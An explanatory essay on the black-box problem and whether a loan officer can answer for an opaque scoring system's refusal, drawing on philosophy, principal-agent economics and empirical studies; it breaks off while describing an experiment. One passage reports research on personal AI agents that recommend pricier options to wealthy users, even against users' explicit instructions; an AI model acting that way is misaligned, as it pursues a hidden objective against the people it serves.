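# The black-box problem and people's willingness to take responsibility for automated decisions

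## What is hidden in a black box, and what it means to take responsibility

The black-box problem is that people often cannot find out, or cannot understand, how an automated system arrives at its results. It bears on responsibility because organisations ask people to take responsibility for those results. Suppose a scoring system, which turns an applicant's data into a number, recommends that a bank refuse a loan, and a loan officer must sign the refusal. The bank bought the system from an outside developer. The applicant, a self-employed roofer, will ask the officer why the loan was refused, and her screen shows a score of 540, a cut-off of 600 and the word "refuse".

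The system is opaque to the officer if she cannot find out or understand how its developer designed it, what it is meant to achieve or how it reached 540. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. It starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that is relevant to knowing the result. The same score can therefore be opaque to the officer and clear to the developer's analysts, and it may become clearer to her after a week's training. Humphreys's standard is severe, since nobody knows every relevant element of a colleague's judgement either. Müller adds that in practice people ask for justification only up to a point, and for more when the stakes are high.

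### Design, objectives and reasoning

The officer does not know the system's design, which includes which past loans the developer used to build it, which facts about an applicant it takes in, and how it was tested. If nearly all the past borrowers drew a monthly salary, the score may be worth very little for a self-employed roofer, and she has no way to see this. Disclosure would mean a document describing where the data came from, whom they cover, what the input variables are and how the tests went. The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, put most weight on an "error profile", which for a lender means the rates of wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, both overall and for significant groups of applicants. They would require developers to calculate it and deploying organisations to disclose it, since it reveals no trade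 secret and helps nobody to cheat. Vaguer statements are much less informative. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a developer's assurance that a hiring system respects "fairness" does not reveal whether the training data favour one group.

The objective is the quantity that the builders set the system to predict or maximise. A computer cannot measure "creditworthiness" directly, so somebody had to pick a stand-in, such as a missed payment within twelve months or the profit the bank expects to make from the customer. A borrower who repays early is a very low risk but pays the bank little interest, so the two objectives would rank him very differently. The officer may believe she is looking at a risk score when she is looking at a profit score. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* gives a parallel from health care, where predicting what patients will cost is a different aim from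 predicting what they need. An objective is easy to disclose. One sentence can name the predicted outcome, and another can explain a cut-off at 600 by stating how many good borrowers the bank will turn away to avoid one bad one.

A black box can also hide the reasoning that led from this applicant's data to a score of 540. Perhaps two late card payments lowered the score, or his postcode did, or something that no one at the bank would defend. *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) describes how a credit model could learn that the quality of people's clothing correlates with their income and score them on it, although nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. Disclosure here might mean listing the factors that weighed most in this refusal, or giving the smallest change that would have led to approval.

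Without anything like this, the officer cannot guess where the system tends to go wrong. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that security staff who use an opaque system to flag possible threats may be unable to limit its use to avoid mistakes if they do not know which mistakes could occur, or why. Likewise, the officer could double-check every self-employed applicant if she knew that the system tended to make mistakes about them.

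A true account of the reasoning may still not answer the roofer's question. Müller argues that when people ask why a credit card was refused, they want reasons that justify the decision as well as its causes. "Your postcode took forty points off" could be accurate without justifying the refusal.

### Where the opacity comes from

Much of the later discussion goes back to a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell, who separated three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the user's lack of technical training, and the way learned models work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts that she separated them because they call for different remedies.

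Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box* (2016) gives two standard defences of secrecy: trade secrets (rivals would copy the system) and gaming (applicants would manipulate their data to get a better score). Cofone thinks the gaming defence is weaker than it sounds. Gaming requires that applicants can change the criterion, that they can do so with little effort or expense, and that the change does not really improve their standing. A long payment history does not meet the last condition, because anyone who improves it has become a better borrower.

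Whatever its merits, a court can order secrecy to end. The American insurer UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about nH Predict, a tool that predicts how long elderly patients will need care after a hospital stay. In March 2026, Cofone reports, a federal court in Minnesota ordered the company to produce policies, training materials and the workings of its internal AI review board, though not to publish its source code. Some of the most telling figures in the case involved no code at all. According to the lawsuit, patients who appealed against a denial won about nine times in ten, and fewer than one in five hundred appealed. (People with strong cases are probably likelier to appeal, so nine in ten is not the error rate for all denials. It is still a number that any overseer would want to see.)

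Lack of training is a more ordinary problem. Even if the developer published all the code, the officer would not understand the system any better, because she cannot read code. Experts can read it for her, and Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, notes that governments and judges already turn to experts for all kinds of complex matters. Without such help, Cofone warns, a person in her position risks deferring to a technical authority that she cannot assess.

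Complexity is harder to fix. In older software a programmer writes the rule, such as "refuse if debts exceed 40 per cent of income", whereas in a learned model a training procedure adjusts a large number of numerical weights, a little at a time, until the model's outputs fit the past cases. The resulting formula may predict well without containing any step that a person would recognise as a reason. Chesterman's example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its own programmers could not explain. Müller distinguishes three degrees of opacity, though the officer sees the same 540 and "refuse" in each. Opacity is "shallow" when the institution could find out the reasons but the person affected cannot, "standard" when the experts do not know them either, and "deep" when the experts could not possibly know them.

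Kroll argues that no system is inscrutable by nature. Somebody decided that the system was fit for its purpose and must have had grounds for thinking so. Others can examine those grounds, along with the system's goals, inputs and outcomes. He considers it malpractice for a controller to deploy a system without such grounds. Cofone and Strandburg argue that the decision-maker chose the type of model, and that choosing a more explainable one often sacrifices little accuracy.

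Kroll seems right about design and objectives. Complexity may stop anyone from tracing how the weights produced a particular score, but it does not justify withholding the training data, the outcome the system predicts or its error rates. He is less convincing about individual refusals, where he mostly argues that people do not need the detailed mechanism, a claim the roofer might dispute. The developer's understanding of the system also does not help the officer as long as the officer knows less about it than the developer does.

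### Disclosing, explaining, understanding

Transparency means making information about a system's design, objectives or reasoning available. An explanation is information meant to make an output or a pattern of behaviour understandable. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a dissertation on people who work alongside robots and software agents, Verhagen (2026) distinguishes disclosing, which answers "what" questions, from clarifying, which answers "how" and "why" questions. In his running example, a rescue robot discloses its goal of saving all injured children first. Its human teammate might wrongly conclude that the building holds many children and few adults. Once the robot adds that children are the most vulnerable, the teammate knows the reason for the goal. At the bank, "the system uses 43 variables, including length of employment" is disclosure, while "the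 score is low mainly because the applicant has changed trades three times in two years" is an explanation.

A designer can put disclosures and explanations on a screen, but whether the officer understands them depends on her and on what she already knows. Verhagen's framework includes the hypothesis that explanation produces more knowledge than disclosure alone. One way to test it is to interrupt people during a task and ask them what the system will do next, or why it did what it just did. A researcher might ask the officer whether the score would rise if the roofer closed one of his credit cards. If she has no idea, a forty-page technical document has given her information but not understanding.

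Asking people how clear a system seems measures perceived transparency, which can be high even when understanding is low. Kroll warns that explanations can turn into "just-so" stories that make a wrong picture more believable, and a short list of factors can seem complete no matter what it leaves out. An experimenter who reports that "transparency" made no difference may have given people different information without improving their understanding.

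### Being responsible and taking responsibility

Suppose the refusal was a mistake. The roofer would have repaid the loan, and without it he loses his business. Whether the officer is responsible depends on which question we are asking.

Causal responsibility concerns what brought about the refusal, which includes her signature, the developer's choice of data and the manager's decision to set the cut-off at 600. Moral responsibility concerns whether it would be fair to blame her. Philosophers commonly require that she could influence the outcome (the control condition) and that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing (the knowledge condition). Opacity causes problems with the knowledge condition. Legal responsibility depends on whom statutes, contracts and courts make liable, and the law can make a bank pay even where no employee deserves blame. Felt responsibility is how responsible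 she says she is, usually on a rating scale. Attributed responsibility is how responsible others, such as her manager and the roofer, consider her to be.

The answers can differ. She may feel terrible about a refusal for which no one could fairly blame her, and the bank may be liable even if nobody who works there feels anything about it. It also matters what she is supposed to be responsible for. Müller writes that when an institution hides a system's workings from its users, they have no control over the output and so are not responsible for it. That reasoning applies to the number 540, which the officer did nothing to produce. But she may still be responsible for her signature, which she could have withheld, at least if the bank leaves her free to disagree.

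Other people hold the officer responsible when they demand an explanation from her, blame her or penalise her. She takes responsibility when she accepts, before or after the event, that she must answer for the decision and its consequences. Before signing, she might reread the file because the answer will go out under her name. Afterwards, she might reopen the case instead of telling the roofer that the computer refused him. A manager may still hold an officer responsible when she blames the computer, and a conscientious officer may take responsibility for an error that nobody else has noticed. Giving a rating on a questionnaire is close to taking responsibility but not identical, because circling 6 out of 7 takes no effort and reopening a file takes an afternoon.

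### Trust, reliance and a hundred loans

Trust is the officer's belief that the system will perform well, and reliance is acting on its output. The two usually go together, but either can occur without the other. Cofone relates that in the nH Predict case, an investigation by the health news outlet STAT found that managers had set clinical staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the tool's prediction. Staff under such a target will rely on the tool whatever they believe about it. An officer can also trust a scoring system and still work through every file by hand because the bank's rules require it.

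More reliance is an improvement only if the system is right. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, while overreliance means following it when it is wrong. Suppose the officer decides yes or no on 100 applications, and the system recommends the right answer for 80 of them. There are only two possible answers, so she decides correctly whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation. The bank then adds an explanation to each recommendation, and her decisions change as follows.

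| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations she follows (of 80) | 75 | 78 |
| Wrong recommendations she follows (of 20) | 15 | 18 |
| Recommendations she follows in all | 90 | 96 |
| Wrong recommendations she rejects | 5 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 75 + 5 = 80 | 78 + 2 = 80 |

With explanations, she relies on the system in 96 cases instead of 90 but still makes 80 correct decisions, whereas perfectly appropriate reliance would have given 100. She accepts three more correct recommendations but also three more wrong ones, so her overreliance rises from 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations (75%) to 18 (90%). She would also have been right 80 times if she had signed every recommendation unread, so her review does not make the bank's decisions more accurate in either condition.

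If the bank asked her only whether she now trusts the system more, or counted only how often she follows it, it could conclude that the explanations were a success. To see what happened, the bank has to know which recommendations were wrong and count those separately. This is difficult with real loans because a bank seldom learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

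## Whether a person can answer for a decision they do not understand

Suppose the roofer's lawyer discovers that the system lowered the roofer's score because of his postcode, and that the loan officer could not have found this out when she signed. Many people would say that she is not to blame.

1. A person is morally responsible for a decision only if she knew, or should have known, what she was doing.
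2. A person who follows an opaque system does not know what she is doing, because she does not know why the system recommended it and could not have found out.
3. So she is not responsible for the decision, or not fully.
4. It would be unfair to make her answer for it, so she may reasonably refuse to.

The condition that a person must know what they are doing to be responsible for it goes back to Aristotle. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, quotes Aristotle's list of what a person may be ignorant of, including what he is doing, whom he is acting on, to what end, and with what instrument. Coeckelbergh thinks the instrument, which philosophers often skip, is the item that matters for automated decisions. A judge who relies on a reoffending score, or a banker who cannot say why the system advises against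 a loan, does not know the instrument well enough, so "there is a sense" in which neither knows what they are doing.

The officer knows that she is refusing a loan, whom she is refusing and what the bank wants the scores for. Whether the argument works depends on what else she must know.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known version of the worry concerns prediction and control more than understanding. *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. An operator who runs a machine as its manual specifies signals that she accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. The same rule applies to something as simple as a candle, though its manual is unwritten. If someone burns his house down while using a candle normally,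 he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

A manufacturer cannot say in advance what a machine will do if it keeps learning while in use. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in a tower block and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, where nobody had enough control over the machine to be able to assume responsibility for the harm. Opacity makes the problem worse, because engineers can test a neural network on examples but, according to Matthias, cannot read off what information it has stored or, more importantly, what is missing.

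The officer's situation is different, since every refusal needs her signature. Matthias rejects this kind of human check in a footnote about a system that looks for lung cancer in places without a pathologist. If an expert were there to check each diagnosis, he argues, nobody would need the machine. The bank has both a machine and a person to check it, so whether there is a responsibility gap depends on whether her signature makes her responsible.

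### Refusing an applicant and discriminating against her

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Mantel and colleagues argue that signing off on a decision is not enough for a person to be able to answer for it. In their example, Herbert, a human-resources manager, rejects April, a Black applicant, on a system's recommendation. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert reasonably believes it is not, because a trustworthy body has accredited it.

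A person can be responsible for an action under one description but not under another. Someone who flips a light switch and electrocutes the neighbour because of an unforeseeable wiring fault is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but cannot know that he is discriminating against her, so he is responsible only for the rejection. The vague phrase "not fully responsible" then has a definite meaning in the officer's case, which is that the officer is responsible for refusing the roofer but not for refusing him because of where he lives.

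In a harder version of the case from Baum and colleagues, Herbert has read the ten best applications himself and put April in his top three. His reasons are good but not conclusive. She has work experience, good grades from Yale, a foreign language and time spent abroad. The system leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so whatever he does is arbitrary. Even if he wanted to sabotage the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he would not know whether to pick her.

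They conclude that a human reviewer without explanations faces a dilemma. The system's recommendation adds nothing when she agrees with it or has conclusive reasons of her own, but when she disagrees and is unsure, she lacks the knowledge she needs to be responsible because the system is opaque. The first claim seems too strong, because agreement from an independent source can be evidence that she need not look again. The second is more serious, but it assumes that Herbert has nothing else to rely on.

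### Which knowledge matters

He might, for example, know how often the system is right. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that a good track record can settle some disagreements without an explanation. How much it settles is easy to work out for a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the system is right in 90 cases out of 100, the officer is right in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

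- system right, officer wrong: 0.90 × 0.20 = 18 cases in 100
- officer right, system wrong: 0.10 × 0.80 = 8 cases in 100

She and the system disagree in 26 cases, and the system is right in 18 of those, or 69%. She therefore does better by deferring to it, but it is right far less often in these cases than "90% accurate" suggests. If both were right 80% of the time, they would disagree in 32 cases and each would be right in 16, so deferring would give her no advantage. Baum and colleagues describe Herbert as being in this second situation. They add that track records are often hard to establish, in hiring as in lending.

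Matthias thinks that statistics cannot settle responsibility. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, he says, errors are still possible. He is right that the figure does not identify anyone who should answer for the stranded executive, but it does change what a user knows. An officer who has seen the error rates for self-employed applicants knows how large a risk she is taking with the roofer's livelihood. She can be responsible for taking that risk, though she still does not know that his postcode determined the decision.

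To answer for a decision, a person needs to know why that case came out as it did. Knowing how scoring models work in general would hardly help, since even their builders often cannot explain a particular score. An account of the individual case is more useful, even if incomplete. If the system reported that a candidate's college, hobbies and postcode had weighed heavily, the person responsible might notice that the college was historically Black and check how the system had ranked similar candidates.

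Baum and colleagues want systems to go further and supply reasons that a person can adopt or reject. Herbert should be able to see whether he and the system disagree about the facts, such as how much experience April has, or about how those facts bear on the decision. In their most elaborate example, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and as evidence of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees that the degree no longer counts but thinks that a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the firm. If the system told him only that it would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he could not tell whether it had discounted the degree, which he accepts, judged the bribe a sign of poor character, which he rejects, or done both. Once he knows, he can overrule the system or change his mind, and in either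 case he understands his decision.

Nobody can read reasons directly off a learned model, so Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that gives nearly the same recommendations for similar applicants and taking the reasons from that. The risk for their argument is that those reasons may have played no part in the original recommendation. Herbert would then feel that he knows what he is doing when he does not, which is Kroll's worry about just-so stories.

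How much a user must know therefore depends on what she is being held responsible for. Knowing the error rates may be enough to make the officer responsible for the risk of relying on the system. To be responsible for discriminating, she must be able to see what counted against this applicant in the system's decision.

### Whose decision it is

In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) separates three questions that people often confuse: who is to blame for a decision (accountability), who can justify it (answerability), and whose decision it was (attributability). The answers can be different people, as when a manager takes the blame for an employee's decision.

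Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter with one job to offer. Deciding alone, she would aim for gender balance but sometimes put team spirit or a rare skill first, and she would be wary of workaholics. Instead she follows an automated ranking without knowing how the system weighed experience against education, or how it treated a commitment to diversity. Her decision rests on value judgements she has never endorsed, and is to that extent less her own. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. The gap would remain even if the values built into the system happened to match Susan's, because she has to know what they are before she can endorse them.

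Zeiser argues that value judgements also enter into the choice of data and of what to measure, so the problem remains even if systems only report facts and people make the recommendations. For example, the designers of Matthias's lung-cancer system made missed cancers very unlikely and took less care to avoid false alarms. A report of "cancer cells present" therefore reflects a judgement about which mistake is worse, even though it sounds purely factual.

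Zeiser's argument is weaker at the bank, where nobody expects the officer to lend according to her own values. She can apply a lending policy she thinks is too cautious and still answer for applying it, provided she knows what the policy is. A system that follows a policy neither she nor her managers have seen is more worrying. Zeiser allows for such differences by treating attributability as a matter of degree, and as more important for some decisions than for others.

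### Choosing a tool one knows to be opaque

Philosophers call a person indirectly responsible for a harm when she is at fault for the ignorance that led to it. Someone who drives at night without headlights, for example, cannot excuse herself by saying that she did not see the cyclist she hit. Perhaps a user who knew that her tool was opaque likewise cannot plead ignorance of what it did. Zeiser accepts that a user who cannot justify a decision may still deserve blame for relying negligently on a black box. Coeckelbergh suggests that such reliance may even be an attempt to offload responsibility.

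Baum and colleagues reply that often nobody is at fault. The developers, accreditors and buyers may all have done their best, and even the least biased system possible may treat some rare combination of applicants badly. Having so many people involved also makes it easy for each of them to blame the others.

This reply works for the particular error but not for errors in general. A bank that runs thousands of applications through a scoring system knows that it will wrongly turn some people away, even if it cannot know that the roofer will be one of them. It can fairly be held responsible for deciding to run the system and for whether it gave people like him a way to appeal. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter on military uses of AI, goes further and blames any accountability gap on deliberate or negligent choices by institutions rather than on the technology. That is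 probably too sweeping, since it leaves no room for errors that careful people could not have prevented.

In any case, the objection applies to whoever chose the tool. The officer did not choose it, though she did choose to sign. Her ignorance is partly her own fault if she could have asked for the error rates and didn't, but not if she asked and the bank would not tell her.

### Deferring to experts

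People constantly act on reasoning they cannot follow. A patient takes the pills a doctor prescribes, and a family leaves its home because a meteorologist forecasts a hurricane. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that this is often responsible, and that using opaque systems on similar terms could be too. She draws on the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that laypeople can have good reasons to believe an expert even if they have not examined the evidence and could not assess it. Patients trust doctors because licensing bodies check their competence. In Ross's view, people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, and other institutions might be able to establish trustworthiness without it.

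Her terms are stricter than this may sound. In a matter that seriously affects people's welfare, she would accept an opaque system only under three conditions:

- neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale;
- no transparent model could practically do it;
- nobody can explain the system satisfactorily in the time available, as opposed to being unwilling to pay for the work.

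Ross expects many systems already in use to fail, and the bank's may well be one of them. If Cofone and Strandburg are right that making a model more explainable often reduces its accuracy only slightly, a transparent model could probably score the roofer almost as accurately.

Zeiser sees another difference between a machine-learning system and a scientist's testimony. Both make the user depend on other people's value judgements, but the system's developers make many of theirs by intuition, without a settled method that an outsider could look up.

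Answering for a belief also takes more than being entitled to hold it. Deference may entitle the officer to believe that the roofer is a bad risk, but it does not give her an explanation to offer him. A family doctor who relies on a radiologist's report is in a better position, because she can phone the radiologist when the patient asks what it means. The officer could do the same if the developer employed someone who could look into individual refusals.

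### Human black boxes

The officer cannot directly observe a colleague's reasoning either. Matthias himself points out that we use examinations, interviews and psychological tests because we have to infer what other people know from how they behave, much as engineers do with a neural network. If people can answer for decisions based on a colleague's advice, it may seem inconsistent to excuse them when the advice comes from a machine.

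Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) found in *The Human Black-Box* that people overestimate how well they understand one another. In three experiments, each with about 400 online participants, they asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood how a human or an algorithm makes a certain decision. Half the participants gave their rating straight away. The others first had to explain in detail how the decision-maker works, which tends to show people how little they know. The average ratings were as follows.

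| Decision | Rated straight away: human | Rated straight away: algorithm | Rated after explaining: human | Rated after explaining: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending (judge) | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Video interviews (recruiter) | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| MRI scans (radiologist) | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Participants rated their understanding of both humans and algorithms lower after trying to explain how each makes decisions, but the difference was larger for humans. The judge's lead over the algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19. In a further experiment, Bonezzi and colleagues told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge the risk of reoffending, and told others that they find it very difficult. The first group's confidence in understanding the judge was inflated, falling by 1.38 points after they tried to explain, while the second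 group's fell by only 0.48. What participants were told made no reliable difference for the algorithm. This suggests that people assume a judge thinks as they would, but do not assume this of software.

These participants rated how well they understood imagined decisions, and nobody asked them who was responsible. Still, the results suggest that some of the special unease about algorithms comes from misplaced confidence in people. That could be a reason to worry less about algorithms or, equally, to ask judges and recruiters for better explanations.

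The comparison rules out requiring people to know everything that influenced a decision before they can be responsible for it. Bonezzi and colleagues note that people's introspection can contain biases they are unaware of, so even an officer who decides alone may not know everything that influenced her. Under that requirement, nobody would be responsible for anything. A more reasonable condition is that she can name the main considerations she relied on and give them up if they turn out to be bad. She can do this with her own judgement, and often with a colleague's if the colleague answers questions honestly, but not with a score of 540 that comes with no explanation.

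### What the officer owes the roofer

Even if the argument about blame succeeds, it does not follow that she may refuse to answer for the decision, because the roofer may be owed an answer whether or not anyone is to blame. Coeckelbergh argues that responsibility is a relation between the person who acts and the person affected, who can rightly ask "Why?". A user who cannot reply therefore fails both to know what she is doing and to give reasons to someone entitled to them. He requires only that the system be transparent enough for her to pick out what the roofer wants and needs to know, not that she explain everything.

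On this view, opacity gives her a reason not to sign until somebody tells her what lowered the score. If she signs anyway, she may still deny that she discriminated against him, but she can hardly tell him that the refusal had nothing to do with her, because she is still responsible for refusing him.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Some philosophers propose to fill the responsibility gap by agreement. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) respond to Robert Sparrow's argument about future military robots that choose their own ends. Sparrow argues that if such a robot killed surrendering soldiers, punishing the robot would be pointless because it cannot suffer, and punishing a human who did not make the choice would be unfair. He concludes that armies should not use such robots.

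Champagne and Tonkens think he has missed a possibility, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A person of high military or political standing could publicly agree in advance to be responsible for whatever the robots do, and receive the prestige of the office in return. The agreement itself would link the person to the robots' actions, much as a convention links the word "chair" to chairs. Without consent this would be scapegoating, but they argue that informed consent can make it fair. They claim only that somebody can accept responsibility if an army deploys the weapons, and they do not endorse the weapons themselves.

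Sparrow had considered a similar arrangement, in which the officer who orders the robots' use answers for them. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes his objection that this officer would sometimes be entirely responsible for actions over which he had no control. Consent weakens the objection, but only if it is informed, and it is not obvious what a person can be told about an unpredictable machine.

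Insurance offers a partial answer. An insurer does not know which house will burn down, but it can still fairly agree to pay for the damage because it knows roughly how many will, charges accordingly and can turn customers away. The agreement might not be fair if the insurer did not know the odds. Matthias's operator also accepts responsibility voluntarily, and she has a manual. The bank's head of credit risk could be in a position comparable to the insurer's if she has seen the error rates, can switch the system off and earns a salary that reflects the risk. The loan officer has none of these advantages, and she may lose her job if she refuses responsibility.

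What a person agrees to also matters. Baum and colleagues want someone to be responsible partly to give decision-makers an incentive to take care, and partly so that April can be justifiably angry with whoever wronged her. A volunteer with the power to stop the system has that incentive. She can also apologise and pay compensation, but she did not discriminate against April, and agreeing to take responsibility does not change that. Zeiser likewise regards blank-check responsibility as a way to settle blame and liability without making the decision anyone's own. Zeiser counts Maximilian Kiener among the philosophers who have begun to study answerability for what AI systems do. Answerability seems easier to take on by agreement than blame, because a person can keep a promise to investigate and explain.

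The officer could fairly promise the roofer that she will reopen his file and press the developer for the reasons behind the score. It would be unfair to ask her to accept the blame for the system's errors while the bank keeps the error rates from her.

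## Opacity as unequal information between users and those who build the system

The bank may know how often the system errs with self-employed applicants, while the officer who signs off on its decisions does not. Economists have long studied dealings in which one side knows more than the other, but they mostly ask what the less informed side will agree to, not whether anyone could fairly blame that side. An officer who cannot tell a good system from a bad one might refuse to take responsibility for either. If she refuses because she knows too little, better information should sometimes change her mind.

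### Delegating to someone who knows more

Principal-agent theory studies cases in which one person (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) and cannot fully check how the agent does it. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, give the example of a car mechanic. The customer wants a good, cheap repair, the mechanic wants to make money, and the customer does not see what the mechanic does to the engine. The mechanic may be incompetent or may replace parts that were fine.

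Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Task delegation from AI to humans*, distinguish two problems by when they arise. Before the contract, the principal has trouble finding out whether the agent has the skills for the job, so she may well pick a bad agent. Economists call this hidden information, or adverse selection. Once the work has begun, she cannot observe whether the agent is serving her interests or his own, which is called hidden action, or moral hazard.

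Watching everything the agent does would not be a sensible remedy, because a customer who could supervise every step of a car repair would have little reason to hire a mechanic. Dowding and Taylor cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who pointed out in 1968 that principals choose agents for their specialised knowledge and so can never fully check their work.

The bank pays the developer to build a scoring system, uses the system to assess applicants, and employs the officer to check the results. The officer is therefore the bank's agent, but she also relies on the system much as a principal relies on an agent. Before adopting the system, the bank may not know its quality (how often it errs, and with whom) or its objective (whether it predicts missed payments or profit). During use, the officer does not know the reasoning behind a particular score or which scores are wrong. She may also lack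 information the bank already has, such as error rates that its purchasing department saw and filed two years ago.

A system's hidden objective can be hard for its users to notice. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) considers personal AI agents that make recommendations using private information shared by the user. It defines "adversarial delegation" as a pattern in which the agent recommends more expensive options, on average, to wealthy users than to poor ones, although nobody asked it to consider wealth. In the most extreme case, the user has explicitly asked it not to. Each user could hardly detect this pattern because she sees only her own recommendations, but a researcher could detect it by giving the agent two profiles that differ only in wealth.

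### What the developer knows and what nobody knows

Dowding and Taylor use Burrell's three sources of opacity to separate the user's relationship with the company from her relationship with the system. Secrecy and lack of training put her at a disadvantage to the company, whose staff know things that she does not know or could not understand. Complexity limits what anyone, including the developers, knows about the system. Dowding and Taylor describe that problem as a lack of information more than an inequality.

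A company can exploit its customers' ignorance. An online shop, for example, might steer people towards products with a higher markup while claiming to match their tastes. An algorithm cannot respond to a user's ignorance like this, but its results can still diverge from what the user wants. In another of Dowding and Taylor's examples, someone believes that he chooses action films, while the system relies on pictures of flames, smoke or damaged buildings because they predict his choices better. At first, both criteria pick out mostly the same films. As the catalogue grows, the system may start to recommend films he would never have chosen, without anyone at the company intending this or necessarily knowing about it.

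What the officer can tell the roofer depends on the kind of opacity involved. If the developer knew that its data contained almost no self-employed borrowers and kept quiet, she can say that it withheld a fact that might have stopped her from signing. She can't say that if the score depended on a pattern no one had noticed. Dowding and Taylor observe that a user who sees only a bad outcome cannot immediately tell which kind of opacity produced it or whom to blame.

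Being able to observe everything inside a system may not remove the second kind of ignorance. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), which discusses AI agents that hand tasks to other AI agents, argues that observing an agent's internal states would not ensure a reliable inference about what it is aiming at. But even where neither the developer nor the officer knows how the system treats roofers, the developer can find out far more easily, because it has the data and can run ten thousand test applications overnight, while the officer has one file and a queue of customers. That is a reason to expect the developer to find out.

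### Delegating to the system itself

In 2021, the information-systems researchers Baird and Maruping proposed that people now delegate to such systems rather than just use them. Guggenberger and colleagues quote their definition of delegation as "the transfer of rights and responsibilities for task execution and outcomes to another". One party is the delegator and the other is the proxy.

Svensson and Keller (2024), in *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe how a person delegates work to a proxy. The delegator first appraises the proxy's abilities, often by comparing them with her own. She then distributes the work, either by handing it over or by negotiating rules for it. Afterwards she coordinates the work by checking progress and changing the rules if necessary, which takes time and attention. The results she observes affect her next appraisal. In this framework,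 opacity is low "observability", meaning that she cannot work out the system's state from what she can measure and already knows.

The harm from this unequal information depends on whether users can judge the system's results. Svensson and Keller interviewed 17 students in Sweden who had used ChatGPT for programming assignments. The students could not see how it produced its code, but they could run the code to see whether it worked. A loan officer has no such test for a refusal, so she may be no better at judging the system after five years than on her first day.

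Svensson and Keller point out that when a system is in charge of executing a task, people usually still hold the human ultimately responsible. For example, the roofer will still come to the officer even if she has handed over the scoring. Baird and Maruping's definition, however, might suggest that responsibility passes to the system along with the task.

A system can also delegate decisions to a person. Guggenberger and colleagues describe breast-screening software from the company Vara, which automatically handles the mammograms it can classify with high certainty and refers the rest to a radiologist. A bank could handle loan applications the same way, with the loan officer seeing only the doubtful ones. She would then be the proxy, and she would need to know why the system had sent her a file. She would have no part in the refusals it issued alone, so it would be odd to ask her to answer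 for them.

### A market for lemons

Hidden information can prevent a sale that both sides would want. The economist George Akerlof gave the classic account in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars as his example. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons" in American slang) and buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price.

An illustration with invented figures shows why this drives out the good ones. Suppose that a good scoring system is worth £100,000 a year to a bank and costs its developer £70,000 to provide, while a bad one is worth £20,000 and costs £10,000. Half the systems on sale are bad. A bank that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value:

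0.5 × £100,000 + 0.5 × £20,000 = £60,000

That does not cover the cost of a good system, so its developer leaves the market. Banks realise that only bad systems remain and will pay no more than £20,000. A bank and the developer of a good system would both have gained from a sale at £85,000, but the developer could not prove that its system was good.

Heinrich, Janiesch and colleagues (2025), in *Decision factors for the selection of AI-based decision support systems*, treat choosing an AI system as delegation of this kind. A system that performs well on one dataset may do badly on new data, and the buyer must make an effort to find out. The researchers asked users to weigh the characteristics of systems that predict when machines will fail. Performance mattered most, followed by effort and transparency. Buyers with these priorities will not put much pressure on developers to be open. But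 maintenance decisions don't have to be justified to the machines they affect, and people who must justify refusals to applicants might rank transparency higher.

### The Delft experiment

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied Akerlof's problem in an experiment. They recruited 330 people online, each of whom made 30 yes-or-no decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned a small bonus for every correct answer and learned straight away whether the answer was right.

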